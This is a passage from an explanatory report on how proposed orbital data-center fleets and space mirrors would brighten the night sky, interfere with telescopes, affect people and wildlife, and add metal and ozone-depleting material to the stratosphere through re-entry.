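However, Boley and colleagues assume that operators will launch every satellite in their filings, when operators often launch fewer. A smaller fleet would put proportionally fewer satellites in view. The team also modeled about 1.2 million SpaceX satellites, but the company asked for one million, which would lower the counts by about a sixth.

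A more detailed model gives a less dramatic picture of a typical satellite. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated how SpaceX's satellites would appear over a year to a large new survey telescope in Chile, at almost the same southern latitude used for the counts in the table. They modeled each satellite as a main body, a solar array and white radiators, using reflection data for Starlink's body and panels. They assumed each satellite needs 400 kilowatts, which requires a solar array of about 1,700 square meters, twice the satellite's whole cross-section in the other model.

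Despite the larger size, most of their satellites came out near magnitude 6, barely visible to the naked eye. A smaller group reached magnitudes 2 to 4 when sunlight hit their solar arrays at the right angle. About 84% of the satellite streaks in the telescope's view were brighter than magnitude 7, and 2.5% were brighter than magnitude 2.

Boley and colleagues write that the two models roughly agree on the range of brightness. The models agree much less on how bright a typical satellite is. In the gray-sphere model, about 60% of the SpaceX satellites above the horizon at 6 p.m. in winter are brighter than magnitude 3. A satellite of magnitude 6 is about 16 times fainter than one of magnitude 3. Part of the gap arises because Jangid and colleagues included streaks from the whole year and all hours of the night, when many satellites are far away and low in the sky. If their model is more accurate,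 the ring would be hard to see from a town, and from a dark site it would look like a faint swarm with bright flashes.

Their result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that the solar arrays point 20 degrees below the Sun, toward the ground. Jangid and colleagues explain that operators often point new panels slightly off the Sun and correct this as the panels wear out. Tilting the panels toward the ground makes more of their sunlit side visible from there. SpaceX has dimmed its Starlink satellites partly by tilting their panels the other way, and data centers that did the same should produce fewer flashes.

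The detailed model also complicates the claim that winter is the worst season. When the team compared evenings and mornings with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon, the telescope had the fewest dawn-dusk satellites in view in July, which is midwinter in Chile. Winter is still the worst season at 6 p.m., because the sky is already dark then and the rings are high in it.

### What the companies promise

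SpaceX has made the only public commitment on brightness. Its March filing called dimming "a core design criterion" and said the company aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7 in normal operation. SpaceX is testing several methods and could shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar arrays or turn them away from the ground. It is also improving the computer models it uses to predict brightness before launch.

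The promised magnitude 7 meets the astronomers' limit only up to 550 km, and all the satellites in SpaceX's May design would fly at that height or above. At 1,000 km, a satellite of magnitude 7 would be almost twice as bright as the astronomers recommend. The filing also calls this brightness a "target," and SpaceX argues that the FCC has no rules on satellite brightness, "nor would it have jurisdiction" to make any. According to Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever*, the FCC has also said that light pollution from satellites is largely outside its control. If so, astronomers would have to rely on SpaceX to limit the brightness voluntarily.

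Boley and colleagues cite SpaceX as an example of an operator that said in April 2020 it would strive for magnitude 7 but has since come to regard this as unrealistic. Those satellites were much smaller than the proposed data centers. In his study of data centers, Hainaut started from magnitude 7 but wrote that this "may be optimistic" because of the large panels and radiators, so he also calculated the effects at magnitudes 6 and 5.

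Tilting the solar panels to dim the satellites would also reduce their power. A panel that points 20 degrees away from the Sun loses about 6% of its output, and steady power is the main reason to put a data center in orbit. A company that has promised only a target for brightness could be tempted to keep its panels facing the Sun.

The other applicants have said less. Scientific American reported that no company besides SpaceX had published plans to dim its data centers.

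### What Starlink's record suggests

SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites on May 24, 2019, and their brightness surprised even professional astronomers. *The Low Earth Orbit Satellite Population and Impacts of the SpaceX Starlink Constellation* (McDowell, 2020) reports that most observers put them between magnitude 1 and 3. The satellites faded by several magnitudes within days as they turned their solar panels, and by another half magnitude as they climbed to 550 km, but remained visible to the naked eye from dark places.

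The company then worked with astronomers on less reflective materials and better panel angles, which made its satellites fainter. The second-generation satellites, called Minis, are more than four times as large as the first generation. Yet Mallama and Cole (2025), in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, found that the Minis at 550 km were fainter than every earlier model when they compared all the models at the same distance. This is the best evidence that a larger satellite need not be brighter.

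A data center of 800 square meters that reflected as little light per square meter as a Mini would be roughly magnitude 5 at a distance of 1,000 km. That is some 50 times fainter than the gray sphere in the worked example, but still about ten times brighter than the recommended limit. Mallama and Cole give an average magnitude of 7.15 at 1,000 km for the Minis that fly at 450 and 485 km. A Mini has an area of a little over 100 square meters, so the data center would be about seven times as large and two magnitudes brighter at the same distance.

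Pictures made by Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, fit this estimate. They show the fleets in an evening sky, first without dimming and then with reflections based on measurements of real Starlinks. In the second case, the brilliant rings shrink to pinpricks that are "barely visible in the evening light," according to Scientific American, which calls this a best case. With Starlink's level of dimming, the fleets would probably not look like the rings of Saturn, though people with dark skies could still see a great many satellites.

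Even Starlink has not met the limit consistently. Rayworth and colleagues surveyed the sky over Ontario and found that Starlink satellites exceeded the limit on about a quarter of the occasions when one could have crossed a camera's view in sunlight. The cameras missed some satellites fainter than about magnitude 6, so the true share is probably higher. The measured share was only about 6% for OneWeb, a rival internet constellation, and more than half for China's Guowang satellites. OneWeb's satellites fly at 1,200 km, but other satellites at similar or greater heights were much brighter, so height alone does not explain OneWeb's lower share.

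Newer Starlink satellites became steadily dimmer from 2020 until early 2024, when SpaceX began to launch a version of the Mini that connects directly to mobile phones. Rayworth and colleagues found that these were nearly as bright as the original Starlinks. They look brighter partly because they fly closer, at about 350 km. But even at an equal distance, they are almost twice as bright as the lower-flying internet Minis, based on Mallama and Cole's averages.

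Size does not seem to be the main reason. Anthony Mallama reports in *Predicted Brightness of Starlink Internet Satellites at 350 km* (2024) that SpaceX told him the phone satellites he had observed were not in their dimming mode. At 350 km, the air is dense enough to slow a satellite noticeably, so an operator may have to turn it to reduce drag instead of glare. Data centers would fly well above that height, but their need to collect sunlight and shed heat would also compete with reducing glare. Rayworth and colleagues suspect that large flat antennas make Starlinks prone to mirror-like flashes. Darker surfaces do little to reduce such flashes, so operators also have to control the angles of the satellites' large flat parts.

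Satellites that have been dimmed can also brighten again over time. Mallama (2026), in *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*, used 1.6 million measurements from a robotic observatory to track satellites' brightness over several years. VisorSat Starlinks, which SpaceX had fitted with sunshades, brightened by 0.6 magnitudes, or about 70%, between 2021 and 2026. OneWeb's satellites dimmed by 0.4 magnitudes over the same period. Brightness measured soon after launch may therefore not hold for a data center's full five years.

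The most encouraging result for very large satellites concerns BlueBird 6, a phone satellite made by AST SpaceMobile. It has about three and a half times the area of the company's earlier model, which should have made it 1.36 magnitudes brighter. *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites* (2026) instead reports that it is 0.55 magnitudes fainter, so it reflects about 5.8 times less light toward the ground per square meter. The likely cause is a set of structures that unfold from the antenna panel and shade the side facing the Earth. A data center that already matched Starlink's dimming would still have to be about ten times fainter to meet the limit at 1,000 km.

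## What would a brighter sky cost astronomers, wildlife and people?

Dimming could hide the satellites from the naked eye, but a large telescope would still detect every sunlit one that crossed its view. Hainaut gives the example of a camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile, which detects objects as faint as about magnitude 26 in a five-minute exposure. The faintest satellite in his simulation of internet constellations is much brighter, at about magnitude 12, even after its motion smears out its light.

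### How satellites spoil an image

A satellite crosses a telescope's field of view within seconds and leaves a bright streak in the image. Telescopes focus on the stars, so a satellite a few hundred kilometers away is slightly blurred and its streak is wider. Software can find the streak and discard the affected pixels, but it cannot recover what the streak covered.

A very bright satellite also overloads, or saturates, the detector. Each pixel in the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, the survey telescope in Chile, can hold about 130,000 electrons, and any excess spills into neighboring pixels. The camera's tightly packed electronics create ghost copies of the satellite's streak elsewhere in the image, so one satellite can ruin much more of the image than the part it crosses.

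Satellites can also brighten the background of the whole image. Some of their light becomes what astronomers call scattered light, which the air spreads across the sky as it does moonlight. Diffuse light comes directly from satellites that an instrument cannot pick out individually. It matters for the naked eye, all-sky cameras and many spectrographs, which split light into its colors and so detect only fairly bright objects. A brighter background hides the faintest objects and means longer exposures for the rest, about 10% longer if the sky is 10% brighter. Sathiaseelan (2026) points out in *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* that astronomers can schedule around some streaks, but not around light from the fleet as a whole.

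Satellite streaks are still rare in images from telescopes with a narrow field of view. Sathiaseelan reports that on an 80-centimeter telescope at China's Xinglong Observatory, the share of images with a streak rose from 0.34% in 2019 to 0.7% in 2023. On a wide-field instrument at the same site, the share reached 19% in summer twilight.

### A simulated year at the Rubin Observatory

Rubin's view is wider still. Each 30-second exposure covers a patch of sky seven full Moons across, and the telescope will photograph the southern sky again and again for ten years. Jangid and colleagues simulated one year of this survey with 998,240 of SpaceX's satellites overhead, half of them in 30-degree orbits and half in Sun-synchronous orbits, at altitudes of 686 to 1,002 km. They left out the other companies' fleets. The work had six stages:

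1. They took the telescope's planned schedule and flagged every image for which a sample satellite would pass within 5 degrees of the center.
2. For the flagged images, they followed every satellite in the same layer of the fleet through the exposure and noted which ones entered the picture in sunlight.
3. They converted the positions into directions in the sky above the observatory and worked out where the Sun was.
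4. They calculated each satellite's brightness from the light that its body, solar array and radiators would reflect.
5. They spread this light along the streak, allowing for blur, to find how strongly it would register in each of the camera's six color filters.
6. They counted the lost pixels. An ordinary streak cost a strip 20 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and one that saturated the detector cost a strip 100 arcseconds wide. A satellite brighter than magnitude 2 cost every detector chip it crossed, out of 189.

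On the worst nights, more than 80% of the images contained at least one sunlit satellite. The average over the year was about 20%, and 82% of images lost no pixels.

The damage was concentrated near dusk and dawn. About a quarter of Rubin's planned images fall in roughly the first and last two hours of the night, when the Sun is less than 25 degrees below the horizon. A typical image from those hours had about 100 satellite streaks, and the average loss was about 7% of the pixels. Across the whole year, one image in a hundred lost nearly half its pixels or more, and the worst lost 96%.

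The team then repeated the calculation with a tenth of the fleet, about 100,000 satellites. The share of images that lost pixels hardly changed, because an image with 100 streaks from the full fleet would still have about ten. The average loss near dusk and dawn fell to 2.3%, about a third of the loss with the full fleet.

These numbers could be too high or too low. Jangid and colleagues say their method probably labels too many streaks as saturated. But they also ignored very faint streaks, which can distort measurements of objects near them in an image, and they assumed that astronomers would know exactly where every satellite was.

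### What avoidance could recover

A telescope can try to point away from satellites. Sathiaseelan describes an earlier study in which Hu and colleagues simulated Rubin with about 40,000 communications satellites in orbit. Avoiding them could roughly halve the share of images with streaks, but the telescope would lose about 10% of its observing time. DarkSky International and its fellow petitioners misstated this result when they wrote that "today's" Starlink and OneWeb satellites alone would take 10% of Rubin's time. The simulation included more than twice as many satellites as are now in orbit, and the 10% was the time lost by avoiding them.

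Jangid and colleagues did not model this kind of dodging because they think it works for a few thousand bright satellites at most. They suggest that Rubin could point east after sunset and west before sunrise, away from the most crowded part of the sky, but they did not calculate how much this would help. SpaceX could angle its solar arrays so they never flash toward the observatory. This would remove some of the worst streaks, but it might send the flashes toward another telescope, and satellites this large would be bright even without the flashes.

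### How much brighter would the sky get?

Hainaut calculated the effect of a million data centers on the sky at three levels of brightness. The table shows his results for about an hour and a half after sunset, with the light given as a share of the natural dark sky's brightness. The lower figure in each range is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the higher figure is for one pointing 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side.

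| Magnitude of each satellite at 550 km | Scattered light | Diffuse light | Area lost in a Rubin image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11–0.15% | 0.6–1.5% | 1–3% |
| 6 | 0.27–0.38% | 1.5–3.8% | 39–100% |
| 5 | 0.7–0.9% | 3.7–9.5% | 100% |

At the best observatories, artificial light adds less than 1% to the natural brightness of the sky. Scattered light from the data centers would stay below 1% even if the satellites were as bright as magnitude 5. Diffuse light is several times stronger and could exceed 1% at the fainter magnitude of 7, but it affects only instruments that cannot resolve individual satellites.

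The last column shows much heavier losses than the Rubin simulation, although the typical satellite was near magnitude 6 in both. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies treat saturation. Hainaut assumed that any satellite brighter than the limit would cause ghost streaks across several neighboring chips, while Jangid and colleagues counted whole chips as lost only for satellites brighter than magnitude 2. They checked that rule against a few very bright streaks in early Rubin images. Until engineers know more about how the camera responds to streaks of magnitude 5 or 6, the loss could be anywhere between the two results.

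The two studies also disagree about background light, but in the opposite direction. Jangid and colleagues calculated that on a moonless night the fleet would brighten the sky above Rubin by more than 1,000% near twilight, with almost no effect in the middle of the night. Some of the satellites they modeled were far brighter than Hainaut's. Hainaut also spread the Sun-synchronous satellites evenly around the Earth, which understates how many would be in the sky at dusk. But Jangid and colleagues averaged the direct light of all the satellites over the sky, and Rubin would record most of that light as streaks, so the background between the streaks should brighten by far less than 1,000%. Jangid and colleagues themselves call for a more detailed study.

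According to NDTV, Ruskin Hartley of DarkSky International says existing satellites have already made the night sky about 10% brighter. This figure probably comes from a 2021 model by Kocifaj and colleagues that also counted debris, down to very small pieces. Hainaut writes that this estimate needs refining. His own model gives an increase of less than 0.2% for some 64,500 internet satellites at magnitude 7, without debris.

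### Would astronomy be over?

Reflect Orbital's mirrors would brighten the night sky far more than the data centers would. Hainaut estimates that each mirror would shine at about magnitude −4.3 even for people outside its beam, some 30,000 times as bright as a satellite at magnitude 7. The first 5,000 mirrors would add 20 to 30% to the natural sky's brightness through scattered light alone. The full 50,000 would add 200 to 300%, making the sky over a remote Chilean observatory about as bright as one near a suburb. In summer, no part of the night would be dark enough for the most demanding observations. The estimate depends on how much light the mirrors leak sideways, which Hainaut had to assume.

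The July headline about telescopes becoming "obsolete" fits this case much better than it fits the data centers. With a million data centers at magnitude 7, the Very Large Telescope would lose 6 to 16% of an image's area early in the night. The Royal Astronomical Society's *SpaceX and Reflect Orbital plans would 'permanently scar' night sky* gives an average of 10%. The telescope would then lose about as much data to satellites as to bad weather, but most of each image would be usable. Losses would drop below 1% for about two hours in the middle of a spring or autumn night and four hours in winter, but never in summer.

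"We astronomers are certainly not in favor of forbidding satellites," Hainaut told Scientific American. But he found that Rubin, the world's most powerful sky survey, could lose most of its early-evening and late-night images if SpaceX's satellites were one or two magnitudes brighter than the company's target.

Satellites also leave trails in images taken by telescopes in low orbit. Sathiaseelan reports that trails crossed 2.7% of exposures in two decades of archived Hubble Space Telescope images. In a simulation of future constellations, the share rises to about 40%, somewhat more than the third that the petitioners cite.

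### The search for asteroids

Some asteroids stay closer to the Sun than Earth does, so they never appear far from the Sun in the sky. Astronomers have to look for them low in the west after dusk or low in the east before dawn, where the most satellites would also be visible. If Rubin pointed the other way to avoid the streaks, it would give up searching for these asteroids.

Rubin typically needs six separate observations to discover an object in the Solar System. As a rough illustration, if satellites spoiled each observation with a probability of 7%, the average pixel loss near dusk and dawn, all six would succeed about 65% of the time. With a tenth of the fleet, this would rise to 87%. Rubin would find many of the missed asteroids later because it returns to the same parts of the sky many times. The greater danger is missing a small asteroid that is visible only briefly before it reaches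 the Earth.

The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that data centers on this scale "would blind us to incoming hazardous asteroids". The pixel losses in the Rubin simulation would slow the search for asteroids but not end it. A large rise in background light at twilight would be more serious because it would hide faint asteroids across the whole image, but this rise is the least certain part of the simulation.

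### Radio and infrared telescopes

A satellite in the Earth's shadow disappears from visible-light images, but it still interferes with radio and infrared telescopes because it produces radio noise and heat itself. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, notes that today's satellites pollute these wavelengths even around midnight. The dawn-dusk satellites would be below the horizon then for most observers, but SpaceX's other half million, in the 30-degree orbits, would pass over the tropics and subtropics all night. Many of the best observatories are there, including those in northern Chile.

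Data centers would give off far more heat than communications satellites. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would radiate about 120 gigawatts. A radiator at 60 °C emits most strongly at about 9 micrometers, in a band that infrared astronomers use because it passes through the atmosphere. The petitioners warn that this heat would raise the infrared background and hinder the study of stars and planets. The 2022 study they cite covers earlier constellations at visible and near-infrared wavelengths, so it does not estimate the size of this effect. Jangid and colleagues left infrared and radio out of their simulation.

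The evidence on radio noise is better. Astronomers using LOFAR detected stray emissions from Starlink satellites, separate from the signals the satellites send on purpose, and found even stronger ones from the second generation. SpaceX plans to send its data by laser and use radio mainly to control the satellites, which should limit the deliberate signals but not the stray ones. The petitioners extrapolate from a different kind of satellite when they write that a million orbiting servers could "blind" radio telescopes across dozens of protected bands. The actual level of noise would depend on how well the companies shield their electronics.

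### Sleep and disease

The presidents of four societies for chronobiology, the study of the body's daily and seasonal clocks, also sent letters to the FCC in 2026 about SpaceX's satellites and Reflect Orbital's mirrors. They represent around 2,500 researchers in more than 30 countries, according to Roya News' *Rising Satellite Numbers Pose Risks to Human Health, Scientists Warn*. LADbible quotes their warning of "a significant alteration of the natural night-time light environment at a planetary scale." The president of the World Sleep Society signed another letter to the FCC that year, which described the alternation of light and dark as "one of the oldest organising principles of life on Earth."

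Light at night can harm people. It suppresses melatonin, the hormone that signals night to the body. The petitioners list associations with breast and prostate cancer, and cite a United Nations report that found "strong evidence" of a higher risk of cancer, diabetes, obesity and heart disease from chronic exposure. But they don't say how much light the people studied received, which is crucial.

Scientists measure the light that falls on a surface in lux. The full Moon gives about 0.3 lux, a street lamp around 10 and a lit room 100 or more. Laboratory studies of melatonin generally use indoor levels, from several lux to several hundred. Cancer studies mostly compare night-shift workers with other people, or brightly lit neighborhoods with darker ones, and researchers struggle to separate the effect of light from the groups' other differences.

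Light from the data centers would be far below these levels. If 90,000 of them were above the horizon at once, each at magnitude 7, they would give about 0.0003 lux in total. Even if each were as bright as the North Star, at magnitude 2, they would give only about 0.03 lux, which is a tenth of full moonlight and roughly a hundredth of the dimmest light in most melatonin studies. Curtains would block most of that. A direct effect on human sleep or disease is therefore very unlikely.

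Light from the mirrors could reach the levels in these studies, so people living inside a beam would have good reason to worry about their sleep. Hainaut calculated about 1.4 lux inside the beam of one large mirror. According to Sathiaseelan, Reflect Orbital is aiming for 0.1 to 2.3 lux in its early tests and eventually hopes to reach around 36,000 lux, which is as bright as daylight.

Public warnings often fail to distinguish between the two projects. In Northwestern Now's *A brighter night sky could damage health and well-being* (2026), sleep researchers respond to both proposals with general statements about light at night and give no light levels for either. In the March 9 letter described in Bergstrom (2026), *AGU joins 28 societies in letter to the Federal Communications Commission*, the societies addressed only Reflect Orbital and objected to deliberately lighting the ground at night.

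### Birds, insects and plants

Wild animals can't shut out a brighter sky with curtains as people can, and many are far more sensitive to faint light. Research the petitioners cite says about a third of vertebrates and most invertebrates are active at night. Many animals change their behavior with the phases of the Moon, so they respond to light of 0.3 lux or less.

The petitioners' strongest examples still come from lamps. In experimental grassland, artificial light cut plant diversity by up to 43% and growth by up to 33%. Lights on the ground disorient young seabirds in Hawaii, including the threatened Newell's shearwater. A study of the endangered little brown bat used LED lighting. Fred Turek, a neurobiologist at Northwestern, says London's streetlights were already affecting the seasonal breeding of birds in the 1930s.

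The effect on wildlife would depend on how bright the data centers are. A clear, moonless sky gives less than 0.001 lux. Satellites at magnitude 7 would add less light than the sky already provides, and only for the part of the night when most of them are above the horizon and in sunlight. At magnitude 2, they would make a moonless evening at least 30 times brighter, enough to affect animals that use darkness to hide from predators or to hunt.

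Some birds navigate by the stars, and the pattern of light may matter more to them than the total amount. Thousands of moving satellites could make the star patterns harder to recognize, even if they barely lit the ground. Orbital data centers could plausibly harm migrating birds this way, but the studies of lamps provide little evidence about it. The risk would be much smaller if the satellites were too faint for the birds to see.

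### Stargazing and sky traditions

A brighter sky would be a loss to people who simply look up, whether or not it affected their health. The petitioners contrast "more than one million moving points of light" with about 5,000 visible stars. That exaggerates the view from any one place, since only about a tenth of the satellites would be above the horizon at once. None would be visible at magnitude 7. If their standard magnitude were 5, Hainaut expects that close to 2,000 would be visible one hour after sunset.

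Marcy describes a more extreme case, in which industrial structures that look almost as wide as the Moon cross the sky in daylight. He assumed solar arrays four kilometers on a side, each with about 20,000 times the area of the satellite in SpaceX's May letter. His description does not apply to the fleets now before the FCC.

Dark skies also bring in money. DarkSky International has certified 34 sites in the US national park system, and in one survey almost half of visitors said they might come less often if the night sky got worse. In one projection, visitors spend $5.8 billion on dark-sky tourism on the Colorado Plateau alone. That is total spending, and the petitioners do not estimate how much of it would be lost because of satellites.

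Traditional navigators in Hawaii and other Pacific islands still cross the open ocean without instruments. They use a star compass, a mental map of the points on the horizon where particular stars rise and set, so they have to recognize stars low in the sky. In the evening, the dawn-dusk satellites would sink toward the western horizon, where some of those stars set. If the satellites were bright enough to see, a navigator would have to pick out the right star among thousands of moving lights.

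## What would burning satellites do to the atmosphere?

Darker satellites would protect the night sky, but they would contain just as much metal, and most of it would end up in the air. Replacing a full Starmind fleet would involve 200,000 re-entries a year, or about 550 a day. According to *Space waste* (Schulz, Glassmeier and colleagues, 2025), all the satellites, debris and rocket stages that fell back to Earth in 2024 left about 890 tons of material in the atmosphere. Starmind alone could leave several hundred thousand tons a year.

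Scientists are much less certain what that material would do, because they have only modeled its effects on ozone and temperature, and the models leave out much of the chemistry.

### From satellite to dust

A satellite in low Earth orbit travels at nearly 8 km a second. Once it falls into thicker air, it burns up mainly between 40 and 70 km above the ground, along a track about 300 km long, according to *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023). Most meteoroids are smaller than a millimeter and burn up higher, above 75 km. Their dust is spread thinly over the whole planet, while one large spacecraft can leave several tons of material along a single track.

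Most studies assume that the aluminum vapor reacts with oxygen to form alumina. As the vapor cools, it condenses into particles, which stick to one another and to the smoke that meteors leave behind. Particles larger than about 10 micrometers fall to the ground within weeks. Those smaller than about 0.1 micrometers drift with the air, which at these heights flows toward the winter pole and sinks there into the stratosphere. In a simulation by Murphy and colleagues, within months the particles began to collect at altitudes of 15 to 30 km and latitudes beyond 40 degrees.

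Schulz and colleagues assume that 80% of a satellite's mass vaporizes and the rest hits the ground. Operators try to increase the share that vaporizes to protect people on the ground. According to *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review of the field, NASA requires that each falling object have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty. If 200,000 satellites a year only just met that limit, they would cause about 20 casualties a year. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to make its satellites burn up completely, which would put even more metal into the air.

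### What the research flights found

In February and March 2023, a NASA research plane flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, at altitudes up to 19 km. Late winter in the far north is a good time and place to look for re-entry dust because air from much higher up has been sinking there for months. Murphy's team, led from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), analyzed more than 500,000 particles with an instrument that draws them in one at a time, vaporizes each with a laser and sorts its atoms by mass.

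Most particles that form in the stratosphere are droplets of sulfuric acid. About half of the droplets larger than 120 nanometers contain traces of metal from meteors. Murphy and colleagues found that about 20% of these metal-bearing droplets had much more aluminum than meteors could explain. They concluded that about 10% of all sulfuric acid droplets in this size range, plus or minus 7 percentage points, contained metal from spacecraft.

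Other elements tie the aluminum to spacecraft. Meteors contain sodium but spacecraft have very little, and the aluminum-rich droplets had no extra sodium. More than 200 droplets contained niobium, and the ratio of niobium to hafnium matched an alloy that rocket makers use in engine nozzles. The team also found copper, lithium, silver and lead. More than 90% of the copper, lithium and lead was in droplets with the spacecraft signature.

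Schulz and colleagues listed the hardware that fell back in 2022, estimated what it contained and calculated how much of each metal came from spacecraft. For aluminum, the share was 67%, close to the 70% or more that Murphy's team had found in the droplets. The agreement suggests that most of the metal turns into vapor, since large molten drops would have fallen out of the air before the plane could sample them. *Spacecraft, Ablation Processes, and Metals in the Stratosphere* (Murphy, Schill and Lawler, 2026) reports that such measurements can often separate a metal's spacecraft share from its meteor share.

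It is therefore well established that the stratosphere contains metals from spacecraft, but not that they cause harm. In 2023, Murphy's team had "not identified any definite implications" of the metals, though they listed several possible ones. They thought direct effects on health or the environment at ground level were unlikely.

### How much metal would Starmind add?

SpaceX's power figures imply that each satellite would weigh 2 to 3.5 tons, but Pultarova's *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026) cites estimates of up to 7.5 tons.

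The share of a satellite's mass that would become alumina is also uncertain. In *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry*, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) used an atom-by-atom simulation of burning aluminum to calculate that a 250 kg satellite produces about 30 kg of alumina, or 12% of its mass. The share could be much higher for the typical satellite described by Schulz and colleagues, which is 36.7% aluminum alloys. If 80% of the alloys vaporized and all the vaporized aluminum became alumina, the alumina would weigh about half as much as the satellite, because it would also contain oxygen from the air.

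The table applies both yields to 200,000 re-entries a year. All figures are in metric tons.

| Mass of one satellite | Total re-entering per year | Vaporized (80%) | Alumina at 12% | Alumina at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 48,000 | 200,000 |
| 3.5 | 700,000 | 560,000 | 84,000 | 350,000 |
| 7.5 | 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 | 180,000 | 750,000 |

Schulz and colleagues estimate that meteoroids leave about 12,300 tons of material in the atmosphere each year. At three and a half tons each, SpaceX's satellites would leave about 45 times as much. The difference is far greater for aluminum, because meteoroids contain little of it. Natural sources supply about 142 tons of aluminum a year, and the satellites would add roughly 300 to 1,300 times that amount. Murphy's team estimated that only about 20 tons of meteoric aluminum vaporizes each year, which would make the ratio even larger.

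Worlds of Physics' *Scientists warn mega-constellations could devastate ozone layer* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that a million satellites could deposit a million tons of alumina. If that total counts each satellite once and each lasts five years, the average is 200,000 tons a year, in the middle of the table's range.

Some published descriptions badly understate the scale. Pultarova's article mentions "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal re-entering each year, but its own figures imply more than a million tons of satellites. NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) says a fleet of 60,000 satellites with five-year lives would lose one "every one to two days," but the correct figure is about 33 a day.

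The table's main weakness is that it treats an orbital data center like an ordinary satellite. In Schulz and colleagues' typical satellite, solar cells make up 1% of the mass and circuit boards 5%. A data center would have far more of both, along with large radiators. It might contain less aluminum and more silicon, copper and carbon. Carbon-fiber parts release soot when they burn, according to *Burning satellites in the stratosphere*, an article from the Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute.

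Many satellites still contain leaded solder. If SpaceX's million data centers had the typical amount, they would release around 2,500 tons of lead a year. Murphy's team was reassuring about effects on the ground, but they were comparing less than two tons a year from spacecraft with more than 700 tons from sources in the United States, so their conclusion may not apply to SpaceX's plan. SpaceX could avoid most of this lead by using lead-free solder, which is already standard in computer hardware.

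### How alumina could damage the ozone layer

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere comes from chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Most of that chlorine is normally locked up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. They hardly react with each other in open air, but on certain surfaces they react quickly:

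HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight then splits the chlorine molecule (Cl₂) into two atoms, and each can destroy ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. Over Antarctica, icy clouds provide the surface for the first step, which is why the ozone hole opens there every spring. Alumina could provide a surface in other places and seasons. It would make the existing chlorine more destructive without adding any, and the reaction would not use up the alumina. Since the chlorine from old refrigerants is slowly declining, the same amount of alumina should do less damage later in the century.

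Ferreira and colleagues based their warning about this reaction on fairly small amounts of alumina. They estimated that re-entering satellites produced 17 tons in 2022 and that planned internet constellations could raise this to more than 360 tons a year. Starmind would produce more than 100 times that amount even in the lowest case in the table.

The best recent estimate of actual ozone loss is much less alarming. Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026), in *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions*, put the emissions from launches and re-entries into a global model of atmospheric chemistry. They calculated that by 2029 all space missions would destroy 0.02% of the ozone in the stratosphere, compared with 2% for the chemicals that governments already regulate. Chlorine from solid rocket fuel caused most of the loss from space missions, and internet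 constellations accounted for only 9% of that loss.

But their scenario involves far less metal than Starmind would. Barker, Marais and McDowell estimate that re-entries in 2022 produced about 960 tons of alumina. This is much higher than Ferreira's 17 tons partly because it includes rocket stages, which made up most of the falling mass. At the growth rates in the 2026 study, the amount would reach just under 4,000 tons by 2029. Starmind's 84,000 to 350,000 tons, at three and a half tons per satellite, would be roughly 20 to 90 times as much.

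As a crude extrapolation, if re-entries caused as much as half of the 0.02% and the loss grew in proportion to the alumina, Starmind would destroy another 0.2 to 0.9% of the world's ozone. That would seriously set back a recovery that has taken decades, but regulated chemicals still do more damage. John Dykema, an applied physicist at Harvard, similarly told the Salata Institute that alumina would slow the ozone layer's recovery but is "not the most efficient way to create an ozone hole." He also cautioned that the loss "could grow in ways that are not proportional," which would invalidate the extrapolation.

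Re-entry also produces nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone too. They form when the heat breaks up nitrogen and oxygen molecules in the air and the atoms recombine. Barker, Marais and McDowell estimated that re-entries produced 4,200 tons of them in 2022, a third of what meteors produce. Vliex and colleagues attributed a significant part of spaceflight's ozone loss that year to these gases, according to Eos' *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth's Ozone Layer*.

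Building satellites from different materials would not solve this problem, and neither would reusable rockets. Starship's upper stage heats the air even when it returns intact, and it weighs about 120 tons without fuel. At 5,000 flights a year, the low estimate for Starmind, about 600,000 tons of returning rocket would pass through the upper atmosphere, nearly as much as the satellites.

### The chemistry nobody has pinned down

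The aluminum sampled by the research plane was inside droplets of sulfuric acid, nearly always mixed with metals from meteors, whereas the usual account of ozone loss assumes a bare alumina surface. Murphy and colleagues write that they do not know whether metal oxides survive for weeks or months in concentrated acid. A coat of acid could also keep chlorine compounds away from the alumina, which would make the ozone loss smaller than the models predict. According to the Salata Institute, Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich has also found large uncertainties in how readily alumina makes chlorine reactive.

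Schulz and colleagues question whether alumina is the main product. Models of meteor chemistry and early laboratory experiments suggest that below 80 km, where satellites mostly burn, aluminum turns mainly into hydroxides, which also contain hydrogen. These would affect ozone in "completely different" ways that scientists have yet to work out.

The other metals could make matters worse. Copper, titanium and niobium readily speed up chemical reactions, and spacecraft already supply far more of them than meteors do. Schulz and colleagues put the copper from spacecraft at 52 tons in 2024, compared with 2 tons from natural sources. *Space Sustainability* calls the behavior of chromium, nickel and copper in the stratosphere "almost entirely unstudied."

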